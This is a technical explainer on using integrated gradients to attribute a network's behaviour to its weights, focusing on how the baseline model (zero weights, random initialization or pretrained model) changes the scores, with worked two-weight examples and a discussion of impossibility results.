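# Choosing the baseline for integrated gradients over model parameters

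## Integrated gradients applied to weights

Integrated gradients divides a change in a neural network's output among the numbers that produced it. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) introduced the method for inputs, to score how much each pixel of a picture or word of a sentence contributes to a prediction. The same mathematics works on a network's weights, the numbers that training sets, of which a large language model can have billions. Applied to weights, the method is used to identify which ones are responsible for something the network does, such as translating a sentence or removing noise from a photograph.

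Integrated gradients needs a baseline, a reference point from which to measure change. A black image is the usual baseline for image inputs, but there is no standard baseline for weights. The choice matters because it determines which change the scores divide among the weights.

### Why one gradient can mislead

Applying integrated gradients to weights starts with choosing a single number to explain, the measured quantity f. It might be a logit (the raw score a network gives to one possible answer), a loss (a measure of error, where lower is better) or a rating of some behaviour. With the inputs held fixed, f depends only on the weights, and f(θ) is its value when the weights are θ.

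The way to score weight i that takes the least compute is the gradient ∂f/∂θᵢ, the rate at which f changes with that weight while the others are held fixed. A single backward pass computes it for every weight. But the gradient only measures the local slope, which can be zero even for an important weight if f has saturated by the time the weight reaches its current value.

Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-variable example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. This function equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 from then on. As x goes from 0 to 2, f rises from 0 to 1. Only x has changed, so the whole increase should be attributed to x, yet the gradient at x = 2 is zero. This is usually called saturation.

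The same example applies if x is a weight. If anything, the problem is worse for weights, because training ideally ends where the training loss has almost no slope in any direction. Gradients there make the weights that did most to reduce the loss look as unimportant as the rest. *IGU-LoRA* (2026), which extends integrated gradients to scoring parameters during fine-tuning, gives a related reason to distrust instantaneous gradients, which is that they tend to vanish in deep networks.

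The remedy is to sum the gradients along the whole path from a starting point to the end. *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients* (2020) illustrates this with the image classifier Inception-v3, plotting the logit of the target class as a picture goes from plain grey to its full colours. Summing the gradients over the whole curve includes the stretch where the logit changes, whereas the gradient at the finished picture depends only on the curve's last point.

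### From inputs to weights

For an input x, a baseline input x′ and a network F, Sundararajan and colleagues draw a straight line from x′ to x. The points on it are x′ + α(x − x′), with α running from 0 to 1. The score of input i is

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

or, in words, the distance the input moved times the average slope along the way. In the example above the distance is 2. The slope is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second, so it averages ½, and the score comes to 1, which is the whole of the change.

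To score weights, let the weights move and keep the data still. Write θ for the target model, the trained network whose behaviour needs explaining, and θ′ for the baseline. Then

IGᵢ(θ) = (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ [∂f(θ′ + α(θ − θ′)) / ∂θᵢ] dα

Every point on this line is a complete network with the same architecture. The intermediate networks are produced by interpolating between the endpoints, without any training. At α = 0.3, for example, each weight has moved three tenths of the way from its baseline value to its final one. A weight with the same value at both endpoints gets an attribution of zero, however heavily the network relies on it, because the integral is multiplied by the difference between the two values.

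*Finding Discriminative Filters for Specific Degradations in Blind Super-Resolution* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2021) applies integrated gradients to the weights of networks that sharpen and clean up images. *Restoring without Forgetting* (Feng, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) rederives the formula for networks that learn one kind of image repair after another.

What makes the scores more than a ranking is completeness: they sum to f(θ) − f(θ′), with nothing left over. The proof is short. Let g(α) = f(θ′ + α(θ − θ′)), the value of f at fraction α of the way along the line. As α grows, all the weights move together, weight i at the constant speed θᵢ − θ′ᵢ. By the chain rule the total rate of change is the sum of what each weight contributes, a step that *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) writes out for inputs:

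g′(α) = Σᵢ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ) · ∂f(θ′ + α(θ − θ′)) / ∂θᵢ

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. On the right, each term of the sum turns into IGᵢ(θ). On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives g(1) − g(0), which is f at the target minus f at the baseline. Hence

Σᵢ IGᵢ(θ) = f(θ) − f(θ′)

The slopes must exist at almost every point on the line. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) states this condition more carefully than the original paper does. ReLU networks have kinks where the slopes don't exist, but these don't affect the integral if the line crosses them only at isolated points.

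Suppose a network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the input is 1, so that f = w₁w₂. If the baseline is (1, 1) and the target is (3, 2), the output rises from 1 to 6, and integrated gradients divides this increase of 5 between the two weights. The gradient with respect to w₁ is w₂, which averages 1.5 along the straight line from baseline to target. Since w₁ changes by 2, its score is 3. The gradient with respect to w₂ is w₁, which averages 2, and w₂ changes by 1, so its score is 2. The two scores add up to 5, the full change in output. A first-order score, which multiplies each weight's change by its gradient at one end of the path, gives the wrong total here. Gradients at the target give scores of 4 and 3, which add up to 7, and gradients at the baseline give 2 and 1, which add up to 3.

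Completeness does not depend on the line being straight. If w₁ changes before w₂, their scores are 2 and 3; in the reverse order, they are 4 and 1. The total is 5 either way. Sundararajan and colleagues defend the straight line as the simplest path, and as the only one guaranteed to give equal credit to two variables that play interchangeable roles and have equal values. Part of the argument for uniqueness relies on a cost-sharing theorem from economics. Lundstrom and colleagues show that this theorem assumes functions that never decrease, which rules out most networks, and they need an extra axiom to repair the argument. They also note, after Lerma and Lucas, that other practical paths satisfy all the original axioms. The straight line is therefore a sensible default but not the only defensible path, and training follows quite a different one.

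Xie and colleagues and Feng and colleagues both run the path backwards, from target to baseline, and both derivations drop a minus sign before the final formula. This doesn't affect their rankings, because both methods rank by absolute value, but absolute values no longer sum to the change in f. From here on, scores keep their signs and sum to f(θ) − f(θ′). A positive score means that moving the weight from its baseline value to its final one increased f, on balance, along the path. When f is a loss, the weights that helped therefore have negative scores.

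### Computing the scores

In practice the integral becomes an average over N points on the line:

IGᵢ(θ) ≈ (θᵢ − θ′ᵢ) · (1/N) · Σₖ ∂f(θ′ + (k/N)(θ − θ′)) / ∂θᵢ, with k running from 1 to N

For each of the N values of k, the procedure builds the blended weights, runs a batch of data through the model, does a backward pass, and adds the gradients to a running total. It then divides the total by N and multiplies each entry by the change in the corresponding weight from the baseline. This takes N forward and N backward passes per batch, plus enough memory for both sets of weights and the running total.

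The number of passes that integrated gradients needs does not grow with the number of weights, though each pass takes more compute in a bigger network. Testing components one at a time, by contrast, requires a separate run for each component, as Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026) point out in *Matryoshka attribution*. N blended networks ordinarily have to run one after another, whereas N blended images can go through a single network as one batch. This is partly offset because each blended network can process a whole batch of examples. The method is linear in f, so the score for an average over examples equals the average of the scores.

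For inputs, Sundararajan and colleagues find that an N of 20 to 300 points usually brings the sum within 5 per cent of the integral, though they used 100 to 1,000 for a highly nonlinear translation network. For weights, Xie and colleagues choose 100. Feng and colleagues use 50 points over 8 mini-batches, or 400 backward passes.

Completeness also gives a way to check whether N is large enough, by comparing the sum of the scores with f(θ) − f(θ′), which takes only two forward passes to compute. In the two-weight network, the approximate total is 5 + 2/N, or 5.04 with N = 50. With N = 1 it is 7, because the only point used is the target, so the scores are just the first-order scores there. A wrong total proves that N is too small, but errors in individual scores can cancel in the sum, so a correct total is only good evidence that N is large enough.

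Random points can replace the fixed grid. Arora and colleagues include one such method, Expected Gradients, in their comparisons. It takes the gradient at a randomly drawn point on the line, and averaging over many draws gives the same quantity. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* explains that weighting some parts of the path more heavily than others breaks completeness in general, so the draws have to be uniform or the calculation has to correct for their unevenness.

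Arora and colleagues' own method departs further from the straight line. It gives each group of weights its own blending fraction and learns, by gradient descent, an order in which to change the groups. They prove that after one step of learning, the expected scores are those of integrated gradients, with the path weighted by how often each number of groups is sampled during training. Further steps move the scores away from that formula, and they no longer have to satisfy completeness.

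### Methods that resemble it

Several other techniques also use gradients to score the internal parts of a network. Some of them also use a path, but they vary something different along it than the method above does.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, define the conductance of a hidden unit, that is, of a value the network computes in one of its intermediate layers. The input travels from a baseline to its actual value while the weights stay where they are. At each point the chain rule splits the effect of the input according to the hidden units it passes through:

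Cond(y) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

Conductance has its own completeness property. The scores in any one layer sum to F(x) − F(x′), but this is the difference between one network's outputs on two inputs. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) later showed, in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, that conductance is equivalent to integrated gradients computed on the hidden layer, along the path the layer's values follow as the input changes.

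*Influence-Directed Explanations for Deep Convolutional Networks* (Leino, Sen and colleagues, 2018) defines internal influence, which is simpler than conductance. It is the gradient with respect to a hidden unit, averaged over a chosen collection of inputs, which may be the points on a line from a baseline to an input. It ignores how much the unit's own value changed, so the scores need not add up to a difference in output, and they can have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues give the example of a network whose last hidden unit computes −x and passes it on as the output. As x goes from 0 to 1, the output falls from 0 to −1. Conductance gives that unit a score of −1, but internal influence gives it +1.

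Xie and colleagues object that both methods change the input and then measure gradients inside the network, so neither can attribute a change in the network's behavior to a change in its weights. In *Explaining Model Parameters Using the Product Space*, Payne, Patrick and Fernandez make a similar objection to conductance and related methods, which they say "completely ignore the parameter space". Their alternative averages gradients over a ball of weight settings around the trained values. They show that setting an image classifier's weights to zero in order of these scores damages it differently from doing so in random order. But averaging over a ball involves no baseline model, so there is no difference in f for the scores to sum to.

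The easiest method to confuse with integrated gradients over weights comes from recent research on circuits, the small sets of components that carry out a given task. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) score individual weights by integrating along a path through activations, the values a network computes on its way from input to output, while the weights keep their trained values. They pair prompts that call for different answers and move the internal activations in 20 steps from those of one prompt towards those of the other. They then score each weight by multiplying the weight itself, the difference in activation on its input side, and the average gradient on its output side.

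Sheng and Fu use a fixed difference in activation rather than the activation's actual rate of change along the path. The chain-rule step in the proof of completeness therefore does not apply, and they say they do not assume completeness. The scores still pick out influential connections. Setting the 10,000 top-ranked weights to zero raised the loss by more than the average for matched random choices of weights in 16 of 18 cases. But Sheng and Fu compare two prompts in one network, and comparing two networks requires changing the weights themselves.

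### Pretraining, fine-tuning and the candidate baselines

Developers commonly train a model in stages. Pretraining starts from random weights and uses a large, general dataset; a language model, for example, learns to predict the next piece of text. Fine-tuning continues from the pretrained weights with a narrower aim, such as following instructions or working in a specialist field. It normally keeps the architecture the same, so each fine-tuned weight corresponds to one pretrained weight.

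The fine-tuning delta, Δ, is the fine-tuned weights minus the pretrained weights. It shows how far and in which direction each weight moved, but not whether the move mattered. Xie and colleagues therefore argue against ranking weights by the size of their change alone, because a large change may serve some other function, and its size is the same whichever behaviour one wants to explain. Arora and colleagues ask the more precise question of which parts of the difference between two saved versions of a model cause a particular behaviour.

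For that question the target θ is the fine-tuned model. Four settings of the weights are candidates for the baseline θ′:

- **Zero weights**, with every entry of θ′ equal to 0.
- **Random initialization**, the weights from which pretraining began, or a fresh draw from the same distribution.
- **The pretrained model**, the weights from which fine-tuning began.
- **The origin of task-vector space.** A task vector is a fine-tuning delta treated as a vector that one can scale, add to others or subtract, and the origin is the point at which that vector is zero.

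## What the scores add up to, and what makes a good baseline

Completeness means that the scores sum to f(θ) − f(θ′). Changing the baseline θ′ therefore changes the total, and usually also changes how it is divided among the weights. A network with two weights is small enough to show both effects by hand.

### One target, four baselines

The earlier network, which multiplies its input by weight θ₁ and then by weight θ₂, outputs f = θ₁θ₂ when the input is 1. If pretraining ends at (θ₁, θ₂) = (2, 1) and fine-tuning ends at (2, 3), then fine-tuning changes only θ₂ and raises the output from 2 to 6.

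As before, the slope with respect to each weight is the other weight, which on a straight line averages the midpoint of its baseline and final values. This gives

IG₁ = (2 − θ′₁) · (θ′₂ + 3)/2 and IG₂ = (3 − θ′₂) · (θ′₁ + 2)/2

The table applies these formulas to zero weights, the pretrained model and two possible random initializations. The origin of task-vector space has no separate row because it corresponds to the pretrained weights.

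| Baseline (θ′₁, θ′₂) | f(θ′) | Score of θ₁ | Score of θ₂ | Sum of scores | f(θ) − f(θ′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero weights (0, 0) | 0 | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Pretrained model (2, 1) | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Initialization (−1, 0.5) | −0.5 | 5.25 | 1.25 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| Initialization (1, −1) | −1 | 1 | 6 | 7 | 7 |

The last two columns agree in every row, as completeness requires, but the ranking of the weights changes with the baseline. The two weights tie when the path starts from zero, and θ₂ gets all of the attribution when it starts from the pretrained model. One random initialization puts θ₁ far ahead and the other puts θ₂ far ahead, which is a reason to consider averaging over several baselines. The fine-tuned model is the same in all four rows, so each row describes the difference between that model and a baseline rather than the fine-tuned model alone.

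### Weights that did not move

θ₁ scores exactly zero when the baseline is the pretrained model, as does any weight with the same value at both endpoints. Yet setting θ₁ to 0 in the fine-tuned model would reduce the output from 6 to 0. The value of θ₁ also determines how much the change in θ₂ affects the output. If θ₁ had been 1 throughout, the same rise in θ₂ would have added 2 to the output instead of 4. This kind of zero score means only that none of the change in f came from changing that weight.

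The baseline determines which weights score zero in this way. If the baseline is the pretrained model, they are the weights that fine-tuning didn't change, including any layers the developers froze. If it is all zeros, they are the weights that equal zero in the target. If it is a random initialization, hardly any weights will score zero.

A weight that moved can also score zero, so the rule does not work in reverse. From a baseline of (0, −3), θ₁ rises from 0 to 2 while θ₂ rises from −3 to 3, averaging 0. The early decreases from raising θ₁ cancel the later increases, so θ₁ scores zero and θ₂ receives the whole change of 6.

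### Adding up the stages of training

Total scores add up across stages, but the scores of individual parameters do not. The output rises by 2 from zero weights to the pretrained model and by 4 from the pretrained model to the fine-tuned one, which adds up to the rise of 6 from zero to the fine-tuned model. The scores for the two stages are (1, 1) and (0, 4), which sum to (1, 5), whereas the direct line from zero to the fine-tuned model gives (3, 3).

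A weight's scores over two stages may not add up to its score over the direct route, because the two stages together form a bent path. The bend changes the individual scores but not their total. With two weights, Green's theorem gives the size of the discrepancy as the mixed derivative ∂²f/∂θ₁∂θ₂ integrated over the area between the two routes. For f = θ₁θ₂ the mixed derivative is 1, so the discrepancy equals the area. The triangle with corners (0, 0), (2, 1) and (2, 3) has an area of 2, so the bend lowers θ₁'s score by 2 and raises θ₂'s by 2. The scores do add up if the three models lie on one straight line, or if the weights do not interact.

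The same problem arises when the baseline is a real starting point for training, which zero weights are not. From the initialization (−1, 0.5), the pretraining scores are (2.25, 0.25). Adding the fine-tuning scores gives (2.25, 4.25), so θ₂ scores higher, but the direct line from the initialization to the fine-tuned weights gives (5.25, 1.25), where θ₁ scores higher.

To get scores for fine-tuning alone, the path therefore has to start at the pretrained model. Subtracting the scores for pretraining from the scores for the whole of training doesn't work. Here the subtraction leaves (3, 1), which would attribute three quarters of the effect of fine-tuning to θ₁, although θ₁ did not change during fine-tuning.

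### Logit, probability or loss

The total also depends on the choice of f. Suppose the right answer has logit z = θ₁θ₂ and the only wrong answer has a logit fixed at 0. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the right answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−z)). The usual loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability.

| Measured quantity | Zero weights | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Part of the total change that falls in fine-tuning |
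|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 0 | 2 | 6 | 67% |
| Probability | 0.500 | 0.881 | 0.998 | 23% |
| Loss | 0.693 | 0.127 | 0.002 | 18% |

Fine-tuning accounts for two thirds of the logit's change from its value at zero weights, but less than a quarter of the probability's change, because the pretrained model already assigned the answer a fairly high probability.

The division among the weights can shift too. With the initialization (−1, 0.5) as the baseline, θ₂ receives 19 per cent of the change in the logit but well under 1 per cent of the change in the probability. Early on the path θ₁ is negative, so raising θ₂ lowers the probability. Once θ₁ is positive, raising θ₂ increases it, but the probability is then approaching 1 and hardly changes.

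Another weakness of a single logit is that its gradients can change even when the model's probabilities don't. Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, show that adding the same amount t to every logit leaves all the probabilities unchanged, since the factor e^t cancels in the softmax. But if t varies with the quantity receiving a score, the gradients of the logits change. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) exploits this by altering an image classifier so that t depends on one corner of an internal layer. Heatmaps based on logits become badly distorted, while those based on probabilities stay the same.

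Both papers deal with inputs and internal activations, but the same algebra applies to weights. If fine-tuning raised every logit by 5, integrated gradients on one logit would divide that increase of 5 among the weights, even though it made no difference to the model's predictions.

Lerma and Lucas conclude that path methods should generally use probabilities, since summing along a path avoids the vanishing gradients that make probabilities awkward for other methods. However, *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) finds that methods that integrate gradients do better when explaining logits. A reasonable compromise is the difference between two logits, which Arora and colleagues use for their gradient-based comparisons on activations. The shared amount t cancels, and the difference does not flatten out as a probability does near 1.

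### Signs and absolute values

All the scores in the example so far are zero or positive. If pretraining had ended at (3, 1) instead, fine-tuning would have lowered θ₁ to 2 and raised θ₂ to 3. The scores would be −2 and 5, and their sum of 3 equals the rise in f from 3 to 6. Their absolute values sum to 7, more than twice the rise. Percentages need care even when the signs are kept, because θ₂ accounts for 167 per cent of the change and θ₁ for −67 per cent.

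Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, describe keeping only the absolute values of attribution scores as common practice for inputs. They object that users often need the sign. For example, a doctor using a classifier that separates healthy people from Alzheimer's patients wants to know which diagnosis a larger hippocampus favours, not just that its volume matters.

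To find the weights responsible for removing blur, Xie and colleagues take the absolute value of each weight's score on every blurred picture, subtract the absolute value of its score on pictures with other kinds of damage, and average over the dataset. Taking absolute values before averaging keeps positive and negative scores from cancelling. A weight that scores −1 on half the blurred pictures and +1 on the other half averages 1 instead of 0. The subtraction can still hide a weight that affects the two kinds of damage in opposite ways. If moving a weight lowers the loss by 2 on blurred pictures and raises it by 2 on noisy ones, its final score is 2 − 2 = 0.

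Dropping the signs of the scores makes sense for finding weights that matter in either direction. But the unsigned scores only rank the weights, and they no longer support a statement such as "these weights account for 40 per cent of the improvement".

### Three properties of a good baseline model

Completeness holds for any baseline, so it cannot help to choose one. Xie and colleagues propose three properties to look for:

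1. The baseline lacks the function under study, which in their case is the ability to remove a particular kind of damage from a picture.
2. Its output is otherwise comparable. Given a picture, it should still produce a picture with the same content, or the scores may pick up changes that have nothing to do with the damage.
3. It lies near the target, so that nothing drastic happens along the path and fewer filters (small blocks of weights) stand out.

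They obtain all three by fine-tuning. Their baseline is a network trained only to enlarge images that were shrunk without blur or noise, and their target is the same network after further training on images with blur and noise added.

The older advice on baselines for inputs only partly overlaps with this. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline whose output is near zero. The scores then add up to almost f(x), so we can read them as dividing up the whole output without mentioning the baseline. They also want the baseline to convey "a complete absence of signal", as a black image does. Morasso and colleagues define a neutral input as one on the decision boundary, where the classifier rates the classes as equally likely.

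Zero weights satisfy the older advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero. In the two-weight network they give an output of 0, and the scores add up to the full 6. But a network whose weights are all zero typically produces the same output for every input, so it lacks every function at once and fails the second of Xie and colleagues' conditions. The pretrained model (2, 1) meets that condition but doesn't follow the older advice, because its output is 2. With it as the baseline, the scores add up to only 4 of the 6, which is too little to explain the entire output but is the right total for explaining what fine-tuning added.

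An uninformative input has no content at all, whereas Xie and colleagues' baseline should lack one ability and keep the rest. Their narrower requirement suits the study of fine-tuning better, but the pretrained model meets it only if it lacks the ability being studied. If it already has part of that ability, the scores cover only the part that fine-tuning added.

Nearness is the weakest of the three conditions. There is a sound reason to want it, because a short path stays among networks that resemble the two endpoints. Morasso and colleagues similarly warn that attributions to inputs become unreliable when the baseline is far from the data. But finding fewer filters makes an explanation simpler, not more accurate. The nearest possible baseline is also the target itself, which would make every score zero.

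The three conditions are also not enough to single out a sensible baseline. Setting θ₁ to 0 in the fine-tuned model (2, 3) gives the baseline (0, 3), which has an output of 0 and is exactly as far from the target as the pretrained model is. This baseline gives θ₁ a score of 6 and θ₂ a score of 0. Setting θ₂ to 0 instead swaps the scores. In a large network, someone could likewise break a few well-chosen weights to disable one ability, while leaving everything else working and staying close to the target. The scores would then only identify the broken weights.

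Sundararajan and colleagues warn of the same problem with inputs. A tiny, carefully designed change to a picture of a microscope can bring the model's score for "elephant" to zero, but using that picture as the baseline would introduce artefacts of the design into the attribution scores. How a baseline was made therefore matters too. A pretrained model has an advantage because its developers did not make it by damaging the target.

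### What completeness does not guarantee

Completeness constrains only the sum of the scores. Giving every weight an equal share of f(θ) − f(θ′) would satisfy it but would be useless. The other axioms tie scores to individual weights. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows formally that input-attribution methods satisfying the standard axioms tend to produce similar attributions. Agreement among such methods is therefore weak evidence that any of them is right.

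A complete set of scores also may not predict the effect of changing one weight. Resetting means returning chosen weights of the fine-tuned model to their baseline values. With zero weights as the baseline, each weight in the example scores 3, yet resetting either one alone lowers the output by 6. These two effects add up to 12, twice the total score, because each weight contributes only when the other is nonzero. With the initialization (−1, 0.5) as the baseline, resetting θ₁ alone lowers the output by 9, although its score is 5.25. The change in f is guaranteed to equal the sum of the scores only when all the weights are reset together.

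### The impossibility theorem

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a stronger negative result for inputs. A user wants to know how a model f behaves when feature j of an example x varies by up to δ while the other features stay fixed. The user has two hypotheses, that f follows a curve g⁽⁰⁾ or that it follows a curve g⁽¹⁾; one might rise and the other fall. The only evidence available is the scores. The theorem has four conditions:

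- The method is complete. For every model, example and baseline, the scores sum to f(x) minus the average of f over the baseline distribution, which may be a single point.
- The method is linear, in the sense that if f is a sum of functions of one feature each, the score of feature j is what the method would give for its own function alone.
- Some open interval of possible values for feature j contains the whole range from xⱼ − δ to xⱼ + δ, and the baseline distribution gives positive probability to the part of that interval outside the range. For a single baseline, this means that x′ⱼ differs from xⱼ by more than δ.
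- The class of possible models is rich. For each of the two curves, it contains every function that follows the curve whenever feature j is within δ of xⱼ, whatever the other features are, and that consists of two linear pieces elsewhere.

Under these conditions, any test that uses only the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Specificity is the probability that the test correctly keeps g⁽⁰⁾, and sensitivity is the probability that it correctly switches to g⁽¹⁾, each taken for the model where that probability is lowest. The two add up to at most 1, and a coin toss that ignores the scores reaches that limit, so no such test can guarantee better results than guessing.

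The proof constructs models with the same score and opposite behaviour. For one feature, let the baseline be 0, the example 2 and δ = 0.5. Between 1.5 and 2.5, one model equals w and the other equals 4 − w, so both equal 2 at w = 2. A straight line connects each model's value at 1.5 to the value 3 at w = 0. Both models give a score of 2 − 3 = −1, although the first is rising at the example and the second is falling. Because the function can bend freely between the baseline and the neighbourhood of the example, any score can accompany any local behaviour.

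This worst-case result doesn't show how often the scores mislead in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues trained and tested ten networks on each of five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all cases, integrated gradients came close to guessing, both on whether raising a feature would raise the output and on whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

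Integrated gradients remains complete and linear when applied to weights, because the proofs treat f as a function of a list of numbers, whatever the numbers represent. Arora and colleagues restate the theorem's setting with their blending fractions as the features, where 0 is the baseline and 1 is the target.

The condition on the baseline holds only for weights that moved by more than δ. With the pretrained model as the baseline, the theorem can therefore apply at most to adjustments to a weight that are smaller than the change fine-tuning made to it. It cannot cover weights that fine-tuning left unchanged or the effect of resetting a weight to its baseline value.

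The richness condition is a bigger obstacle. It is mild for inputs, because ReLU networks can represent any piecewise linear function of their inputs. But a fixed architecture restricts how f can depend on the weights. The condition requires functions where weight j has the same effect whatever the other weights are. In the two-weight network, setting θ₂ to 0 removes all influence of θ₁, so no input produces such a function, except in the trivial case where the curve is flat. The same problem affects most weights in a deep network, since zeros in later layers can cancel their effect. The theorem as proved therefore does not apply to the weights of a fixed architecture.

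The practical warning still applies, as the two-weight network shows. From a baseline of (1, −5) to the target (2, 3), θ₁ scores −1 and θ₂ scores 12, which correctly sum to 11. At the target, the slope with respect to θ₁ is 3, so lowering θ₁ would reduce the output, even though its negative score suggests the opposite. The score is negative because θ₂ is negative along most of the path.

Arora and colleagues note that the theorem does not cover their method, whose learned scores are neither complete nor linear. Falling outside the theorem does not show that the method is accurate, and they seem to recognise this. They put more weight on the fact that it directly optimises a loss chosen by the user, which is the kind of remedy Bilodeau and colleagues call for.

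Bilodeau and colleagues also suggest querying the model repeatedly. In one of their examples, detecting whether a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features takes roughly 20,000 evaluations, and that number grows exponentially with the number of features. An exhaustive search over billions of weights is therefore infeasible, but testing one chosen group only requires resetting it, running the model again and measuring f. Integrated gradients can narrow down which groups to test.

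## Zero weights as the baseline

When the baseline is zero, the formula for the score of weight i becomes

IGᵢ(θ) = θᵢ · ∫₀¹ [∂f(αθ) / ∂θᵢ] dα

and the scores sum to f(θ) − f(0). A network whose weights and biases are all zero gives every possible answer a logit of 0, whatever the input, so softmax gives each of K answers the same probability, 1/K. If f is a logit, the scores therefore divide up the whole logit. If f is the usual loss, they divide up the fall from ln K to the trained model's loss. For a language model that chooses among 128,000 tokens (pieces of text), the loss at zero is 11.8. The fall from there covers everything the model has learned, from spelling and grammar to whatever fine-tuning added.

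Anyone who uses a zero baseline has to specify whether it covers all parameters or only some. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, information can bypass each layer unchanged. If only the matrices inside the layers are set to zero, the model still predicts the next token from the embedding (the stored vector) of the current one.

### Shrinking all the weights or only some

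People use "zero baseline" for two different procedures. One shrinks all the weights together, along the path αθ. The other shrinks a chosen group G, such as the weights of one neuron, and leaves the rest at their trained values. In the second case the baseline is the target model without G, and completeness says that

Σ IGᵢ over the weights in G = f(θ) − f(θ with G set to zero)

The right-hand side is exactly the effect of deleting the group. If G contains a single weight, that weight's score is the effect of deleting it.

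The two procedures can give quite different scores. In the two-weight network with target (2, 3), each weight scores 3 when both shrink together and 6 when it shrinks alone. Scores from separate groups also do not sum to f(θ) − f(0), because each group has its own baseline.

### When the path adds nothing

Take a network with L layers of weights, ReLUs between them and no biases, and let f be one of its logits. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z). Multiplying every weight by α therefore multiplies the first layer's output by α, the second layer's by α² (once for its own weights and once for its input), and so on up to the last layer:

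f(αθ) = α^L · f(θ)

Mathematicians call such a function homogeneous of degree L. Differentiating both sides with respect to θᵢ shows that the slope at αθ is α^(L−1) times the slope at θ. The integral of α^(L−1) from 0 to 1 is 1/L, so

IGᵢ(θ) = (1/L) · θᵢ · ∂f(θ)/∂θᵢ

This is the weight times its local gradient, divided by a constant. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021) prove the equivalent result for inputs in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*. If a function is homogeneous of degree k, integrated gradients from a zero input equal input times gradient, divided by k. A ReLU network without biases is homogeneous of degree 1 in its input, and they recommend removing biases so that a single backward pass is enough to compute these integrated gradients.

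The property that saves computation for inputs is a drawback for weights. Integrating was meant to catch important weights that the gradient at the target can miss, but a weight with zero gradient there still scores zero. This is because scaling all the weights by the same positive number doesn't change which ReLUs are on, so each network on the path produces a scaled-down version of the target's output. With 12 layers, the output halfway along the path is 1/4,096 of its final value, and half of the total change comes in the last 6 per cent of the path. As a result, a grid approximation with 50 points overstates the total by about 12 per cent.

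A loss behaves slightly differently, because softmax is not homogeneous. The logits still grow as α^L, however, and substituting β = α^L into the integral gives

IGᵢ(θ) = (1/L) · θᵢ · Σ_c [∂y_c/∂θᵢ] · ∫₀¹ ℓ_c(βy) dβ

Here y is the list of the target's logits, y_c is the logit of answer c, and ℓ_c is the slope of the loss with respect to that logit. The path affects only the last factor, replacing the slope of the loss at the target with the average slope as the logits grow from zero to their full size.

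Averaging the gradient over the path can correct for saturation in the loss. In the two-weight network, where the right answer has a logit of 6 and the wrong one has 0, the slope of the loss is −0.0025 at the target but averages −0.115 over the path, which is 47 times as steep. Both weights' scores grow by the same factor, so their order stays the same. The order can change when f depends on several logits or averages over several examples, because each logit or example has its own factor. Examples that the model already answers confidently then count for more than they do in the local gradient. But a weight whose gradient is zero for every logit still scores zero.

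Biases break the pattern because a bias in a late layer passes through fewer layers of weights than one in an early layer. Parts of the output therefore shrink at different rates, and ReLUs can switch on or off along the path. In transformers, attention and normalization also break the pattern. Integrating along the path does add information in these networks, but the simple case is a reason to check how much. The result can be compared with each weight multiplied by its local gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute.

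### Every layer gets the same total

In the same bias-free network, multiplying the weights of any one layer by 1 + s multiplies every logit by 1 + s. It makes no difference which layer it is. The rate at which a loss ℓ responds must therefore be the same for every layer l:

Σ θᵢ · ∂ℓ/∂θᵢ over the weights in layer l = Σ_c y_c · ∂ℓ/∂y_c

The right-hand side does not depend on l. Since the equation holds at every point on the path, integrating it gives each layer the same total score, (f(θ) − f(0))/L, whether f is a loss or a logit. In a 12-layer network, each layer gets one twelfth of f(θ) − f(0) whatever the network has learned, so comparing layers by their totals is pointless.

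*Pruning neural networks without any data by iteratively conserving synaptic flow* (Tanaka, Yamins and colleagues, 2020) proves the equation as a conservation law for weight times gradient. The proof first shows that, for a single hidden neuron, the products for the incoming weights and bias have the same sum as those for the outgoing weights. Applying this neuron by neuron gives the law for whole layers. In networks with biases, the sum that stays constant across layers is the total for layer l's weights plus the totals for the biases in layer l and all later layers.

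The law also means that the average score in a layer is inversely proportional to the layer's size. If one layer has a million weights and another has 10,000, the larger layer's average score is a hundredth of the smaller one's. Tanaka and colleagues use this to explain layer-collapse, a failure that can occur in pruning, which means deleting weights to make a network smaller. Some pruning methods score all the weights once and delete the lowest-scoring ones. If they delete enough, they remove the largest layer completely and leave a network that can't be trained. The researchers found the predicted relationship between layer size and average score in VGG-19, an image classifier, before training. The same bias affects integrated gradients from zero, so a ranking across the whole network tends to favour weights in small layers.

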